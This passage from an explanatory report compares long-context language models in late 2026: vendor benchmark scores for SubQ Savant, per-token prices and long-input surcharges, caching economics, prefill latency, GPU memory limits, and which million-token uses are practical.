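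On other tests Subquadratic places the model between the smaller and middle-sized models of the leading companies:

| Test | SubQ Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over several documents) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| DeepSWE (software tasks) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| Fin-RATE (financial tasks) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 46.4 |
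| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

The company published all of these figures itself, three days before this was written. They suggest that sparse attention hasn't badly hurt the model's general ability, though the gap to Sonnet on financial work is wide.

Outside checks exist for an earlier model. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) describes how the company took an openly available model, replaced its full attention and trained it on increasingly long sequences, up to two million tokens. It then trained the model on about a trillion tokens of books, documents and code. The model found a single needle 100% of the time at one and two million tokens, and 98% at six and twelve million, while comparing only 0.13% of the token pairs. It scored 99.12% on RULER, but that test used only 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the company measured one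 attention layer as 56 times faster than FlashAttention-2, an improved version of FlashAttention.

Subquadratic says that Appen, a firm that sells data and evaluation services, independently verified these results. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reports that some observers had compared the company to Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing startup, and that outside tests have since supported much of what it claimed, though doubts remain. Near-perfect needle scores at twelve million tokens are impressive, but the experiment on Qwen showed that this kind of task needs the fewest entries.

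Subquadratic had promised a window of twelve million tokens when it launched in May. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, told the technology news site SiliconANGLE that the window is smaller because he wants customers to get used to four million first (Dotson, 2026). The businesses the company has worked with usually give their models only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even when the model accepts a million.

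## Which uses are practical at the end of 2026?

Businesses that give their models 100,000 to 200,000 tokens when a million would fit may be doing so to save money. In December 2026, reading a million tokens once costs between 10 cents and about $20, depending on the model. The cost depends more on how often people ask about the same text than on which leading model they use. For some uses, speed or accuracy matters more than price.

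### Windows and list prices

These are prices per million tokens.

| Model | Window | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra, input up to 272,000 | 1,050,000 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra, longer input | 1,050,000 | $20.00 | $2.00 | $75.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
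| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 1,000,000 | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | 1,000,000 | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 |
| SubQ Savant | 4,000,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

*Argon's window is AI Toolbox's figure for Gemini 4 models. OpenAI's price list doesn't include windows.*

Anthropic cut Fable's price with version 5.2, from $10 for input and $50 for output. Google Cloud raised Gemini 4 Argon's price when the introductory rate of $2 for input and $10 for output ended on November 30. The DeepSeek prices come from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, which adds that early outside tests support the model's value for money more than a clear lead in ability. By its maker's own scores, Savant is closer to the leading companies' smaller models than to Fable or Astra. An 80-fold difference in price therefore doesn't mean that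 the same work costs 80 times less.

### How surcharges on long inputs came and went

The three largest American developers all used to charge more per token for long inputs. Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro if the prompt had at most 200,000 tokens and $2.50 if it was longer. The longer prompts also raised the price of output from $10 to $15 per million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same pattern, with input prices of $2 and $4.

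Anthropic dropped its premium for long requests on March 13, 2026. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, it promised the same price per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, and full rate limits at every length. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, was surprised, because OpenAI still charged more for GPT-5.4 above 272,000 tokens and Google for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000.

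Google's price table lists one input price for each Gemini 4 model. A general footnote on the same page still mentions higher rates above 200,000 tokens, but the table lists none for Gemini 4, so the sums below use the single price. OpenAI kept its surcharge for long inputs to GPT-6 Astra, but shows it only on that model's own page. Its general price list has one rate each for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the surcharge may apply to GPT-6.2 as well.

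OpenAI applies the GPT-6 Astra surcharge to the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises the price to $5.44. For an agent with 300,000 tokens of cached history, rereading that history costs 60 cents per turn on GPT-6 Astra and 6 cents on Fable 5.2. A developer using GPT-6 Astra has good reason to compact the history before it reaches 272,000 tokens.

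With full attention, a surcharge for long requests would make sense, because in the 70-billion-parameter example model a request of 900,000 tokens takes about 8.7 times as many operations per token as one of 9,000. A developer that charges the same price per token for both must either use a form of attention that needs less computation or use revenue from short requests to cover the cost of long ones. DeepSeek has published a form of attention that needs less computation, which would explain its flat price. Anthropic hasn't published how its models handle long inputs, so either explanation could account for its flat price.

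### What one reading costs

The 40-page contract from the retrieval example has about 27,000 tokens. At ten tokens a line, a codebase of 100,000 lines has about a million tokens, about as many as the lawyer's case file of 2,000 letters. An hour of video with sound takes 342,000 tokens at Gemini's default rate.

The table shows the cost of reading the contract and the million-token text in three situations. In "once", the model reads the text for a single question. In "100 questions", all the questions are about the same text and arrive while it is still cached. In "100 texts", the text is new each time.

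| Model | Contract, once | Contract, 100 questions | Million tokens, once | Million tokens, 100 questions | Million tokens, 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.22 | $0.80 | $8.00 | $29.80 | $800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.22 | $1.34 | $8.00 | $49.60 | $800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.27 | $3.01 | $18.44 | $205.61 | $1,844 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.11 | $0.64 | $4.00 | $23.80 | $400 |
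| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.004 | $0.01 | $0.15 | $0.45 | $15 |
| SubQ Savant | $0.003 | $0.03 | $0.10 | $1.09 | $10 |

*Input only, including the charge for writing to the cache. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens, so its figures are for a text of that length. If OpenAI's surcharge applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, its last three figures double.*

A text of exactly a million tokens leaves no room for an answer in a million-token window, so the user has to trim it slightly.

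An hour of video is easiest to price for Gemini, because it contains too many images for one request to Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Processing it once with Argon would cost $1.37, and answering a hundred questions about it would cost $8.14. Processing a hundred different hours of video would cost about $137.

Output costs extra. On Fable 5.2, a 1,000-token answer costs 4 cents, which hardly matters after an $8 reading. For the contract, though, a hundred such answers cost $4.00, while the reading for them costs 80 cents. Reasoning for 10,000 tokens before each answer adds 40 cents per question, nearly twice the cost of reading the contract for the first time.

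### A hundred questions about the same text

Caching changes which model is cheapest. Savant costs less than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for reading a new text, but DeepSeek charges a third as much for rereading it off-peak, so DeepSeek is cheaper after eight rereadings. DeepSeek's peak rates are twice as high, and at those rates it becomes cheaper after about 50 rereadings. In early September, DeepSeek defined peak hours as two periods each weekday, totaling seven hours, so a user can schedule much of this work outside them.

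The low prices for repeated questions apply only if the cache survives between them. Anthropic's cheapest cache lasts five minutes after its last use, so a lawyer who asks one question a day about the case file pays at least $8 each time, or $800 for a hundred questions. DeepSeek keeps long-range caches on disk for at least 72 hours, so the same hundred questions would cost about 45 cents.

Rereading cached text is cheap, which also weakens the price argument for search. On Fable 5.2, a million cached tokens cost as much as 25,000 new ones, which is less than the cost of reading the contract uncached. In the test with machine manuals, search gave the model about 8,400 tokens per question. As new tokens, these would cost about 7 cents on Fable 5.2, compared with 20 cents for the whole case file from the cache. Many users would pay 13 cents more to avoid missing a clause, provided that the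 model notices the clause when it is in the input.

### Text that changes

A codebase changes while people work on it, and a cache is valid only up to the first change. If a developer edits a file in the middle of the million-token prompt, Fable 5.2 has to process the second half again, and the next question costs $5.10 instead of 20 cents. The software can avoid most of this cost by leaving the old file in place and adding the new version at the end. Adding a 3,000-token file costs 3 cents, but the window needs room for it and the model has to use the newer version.

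Caching can't help when the texts are entirely new each time, such as the files of a different client or the day's news, which is why the last column of the table is so much larger than the one before it. Reading 10,000 different contracts a month would cost a firm about $2,160 on Fable 5.2 and about $40 on DeepSeek off-peak. Reading 10,000 case files a month would cost $80,000 on Fable 5.2.

Users who can wait pay less. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it can take up to eight. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount on batch requests, which would lower the price of having Fable 5.2 read the case file to $4. These discounts suit the new texts best, because a person is rarely waiting for the result of a batch job.

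### How long the user waits

In the tests already described, the first token took 65 seconds at a million tokens with full attention and 10 to 28 seconds with sparse attention. At ten million tokens, it took 76 minutes with full attention and about eight to ten minutes with sparse attention. We can't infer from these times how long Fable, Astra or Argon takes, because those models may have more hardware behind each request and also more users waiting for it.

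A lawyer can wait a minute for a model to process a million tokens. At 0.75 words per token, that is 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A minute is too long for a spoken conversation, where even a few seconds of silence makes it seem that the call has dropped, and for suggestions that appear as a programmer types. Both uses are possible if the service has already processed the long text and only the latest words are new.

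Agents also depend on caching. Without a cache, a wait of even 20 seconds per turn would add more than an hour to the 200-turn session described earlier. With a cache, the model processes only the 2,500 new tokens each turn, though it compares each of them with the whole history. For the example model with 500,000 tokens of history, that takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured, eight H100 GPUs would need about a second for this, compared with about 100 seconds to process the whole history.

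Paying for speed probably helps less with long inputs than the advertised speedup suggests. Anthropic charges double for a "fast mode" that makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster, but it describes the mode as faster output. If the user is waiting for a million tokens of prefill, most of the wait remains even with faster output.

### Memory and the machines that provide it

A service needs enough GPU memory for the caches of everyone it is answering at that moment. A server with eight of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs has 2,304 GB. After storing the example model's parameters, it has room for the caches of six users with a million tokens each. The parameters of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take up more memory, 511 GB, but each user's cache takes only 890 MB, so about 2,000 such caches would fit. With that many users, computation rather than memory would prevent the server from answering at a good speed.

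In May 2026, Google charged $4.50 an hour to keep a million tokens in the cache of Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than the $4.00 it charged to read them uncached. Keeping the case file cached for an eight-hour working day cost $36. Reading it from the cache cost 40 cents, so storage saved money only for someone who asked more than about one question an hour. The storage price includes Google's profit, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of the hardware.

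When DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, it cut the off-peak price of new input by about a third, from $0.22 to $0.15, and the price of cached input by more than half, from $0.007 to $0.003. The design would predict lower prices, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company's announcement, attributes them to the smaller cache.

Because capacity is limited, providers set rate limits. On the lowest tier that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, a customer may send 5,000 requests a minute but only a million tokens, so one input of the maximum length uses 92% of the minute's token allowance. The highest listed tier allows 40 million tokens a minute, enough for 43 such inputs.

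Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode, so running them on different chips can be worthwhile. Decode needs HBM, the fast, expensive stacked memory next to a large GPU, while prefill can use slower memory. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a GPU designed for prefill, with 128 GB of the cheaper type of memory that graphics cards use.

Operators can store idle caches on disk. V4.1-Flash's cache is small enough that a petabyte (a million gigabytes) holds more than a million conversations of a million tokens each, compared with about 3,000 for the example model. In its announcement, DeepSeek invites companies planning large installations of V4.1-Flash to get in touch, and it has in mind a setup of 2,000 GPUs with a storage cluster.

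### Sorting the uses

The table sorts uses by what a person or company could reasonably do in December 2026, with the limit that they would meet first.

| Use | Tokens | First limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | | |
| Questions about a contract | 27,000 | Accuracy: the model can still miss a clause |
| Summary of an hour's recorded meeting | 90,000 | Accuracy: names and speakers |
| Coding agent with a few hundred turns | up to 500,000 | Price: about $15 for rereading on Fable 5.2 |
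| Looking up facts in an archive with many users | 1 million | Price: 24 to 50 cents a question on most leading models |
| **Practical at a price** | | |
| Questions about thousands of different videos | 342,000 per hour | Price: $1.37 per hour of video on Argon |
| A new million-token file for each question | 1 million | Price: $4 to $18 on leading models |
| Whole codebase in context during editing | 1 million | Price: up to $5 or so after each edit on Fable 5.2 |
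| Archive of four million tokens | 4 million | Accuracy: mostly the maker's own evidence |
| **Out of reach** | | |
| Spoken conversation about a long text supplied on the spot | 1 million | Waiting time |
| Exact counts or running totals from one reading | 1 million | Accuracy |
| Several minutes of high-resolution video generated as one sequence | 1.3 million per minute | Computation |
| The whole Linux kernel in context | 400 million | Computation |
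| Eight months of screen recordings | 10 billion | Memory |

Some of the limits can be avoided. An agent can count the complaints in the case file by running a small model on each letter, so the third group includes this task only when one model reads the whole file and answers at once. Searching the Linux kernel is routine, but the example model would need more than five weeks on 128 H100 GPUs to read it all with full attention. Even in DeepSeek's newest format, the screen recordings would need 8.9 TB of cache for one user, which would take 31 Rubin GPUs to hold.

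Whether a use belongs in the first or second group depends on who is paying. Four dollars is little for a lawyer with a million-dollar dispute but too much for a free chatbot. The accuracy limits are harder to overcome by spending more, since a more expensive model may still miss the clause on variations.

### Would Google still hold back ten million tokens?

According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind withheld the ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of high costs. That account is secondhand, but the example model's requirements make it plausible. With full attention, the model would need 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations to read ten million tokens once, about 90 times as many as for a million. This would take 74 hours on one H100 at the speed Yang and colleagues measured. The cache would take 3.3 TB, which fills 12 of today's Rubin GPUs for one user. Google hasn't published enough detail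 about the design of Gemini 1.5 Pro to determine how close these figures are to the compute and memory it would need.

Most of that time and memory can now be avoided. Sparse attention cut Qwen's wait at that length about eightfold, and the ten-million-token cache would take 8.9 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's format. Reading all ten million tokens would cost $1 at Savant's price per token, though Savant accepts only four million. It would cost $40 at Argon's price, which some customers would pay for an important enough question.

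Cost alone would therefore be a weak reason not to sell a ten-million-token model today. But in Kubicek and colleagues' test at that length, models scored below 20 on questions that linked three or more papers, and those are the questions for which someone would want so much text in one context. A customer who needs a fact from one document can search for it at a fraction of the price. The wait of several minutes is also too long for a chat product. Google may have reached the same conclusion, since Gemini 4 still has a window of about a million tokens, two and a half years after Gemini 1.5 Pro reached two million. If Google did sell a ten-million-token model now, it would probably work best as an overnight service for research archives, with the caches stored on disk.
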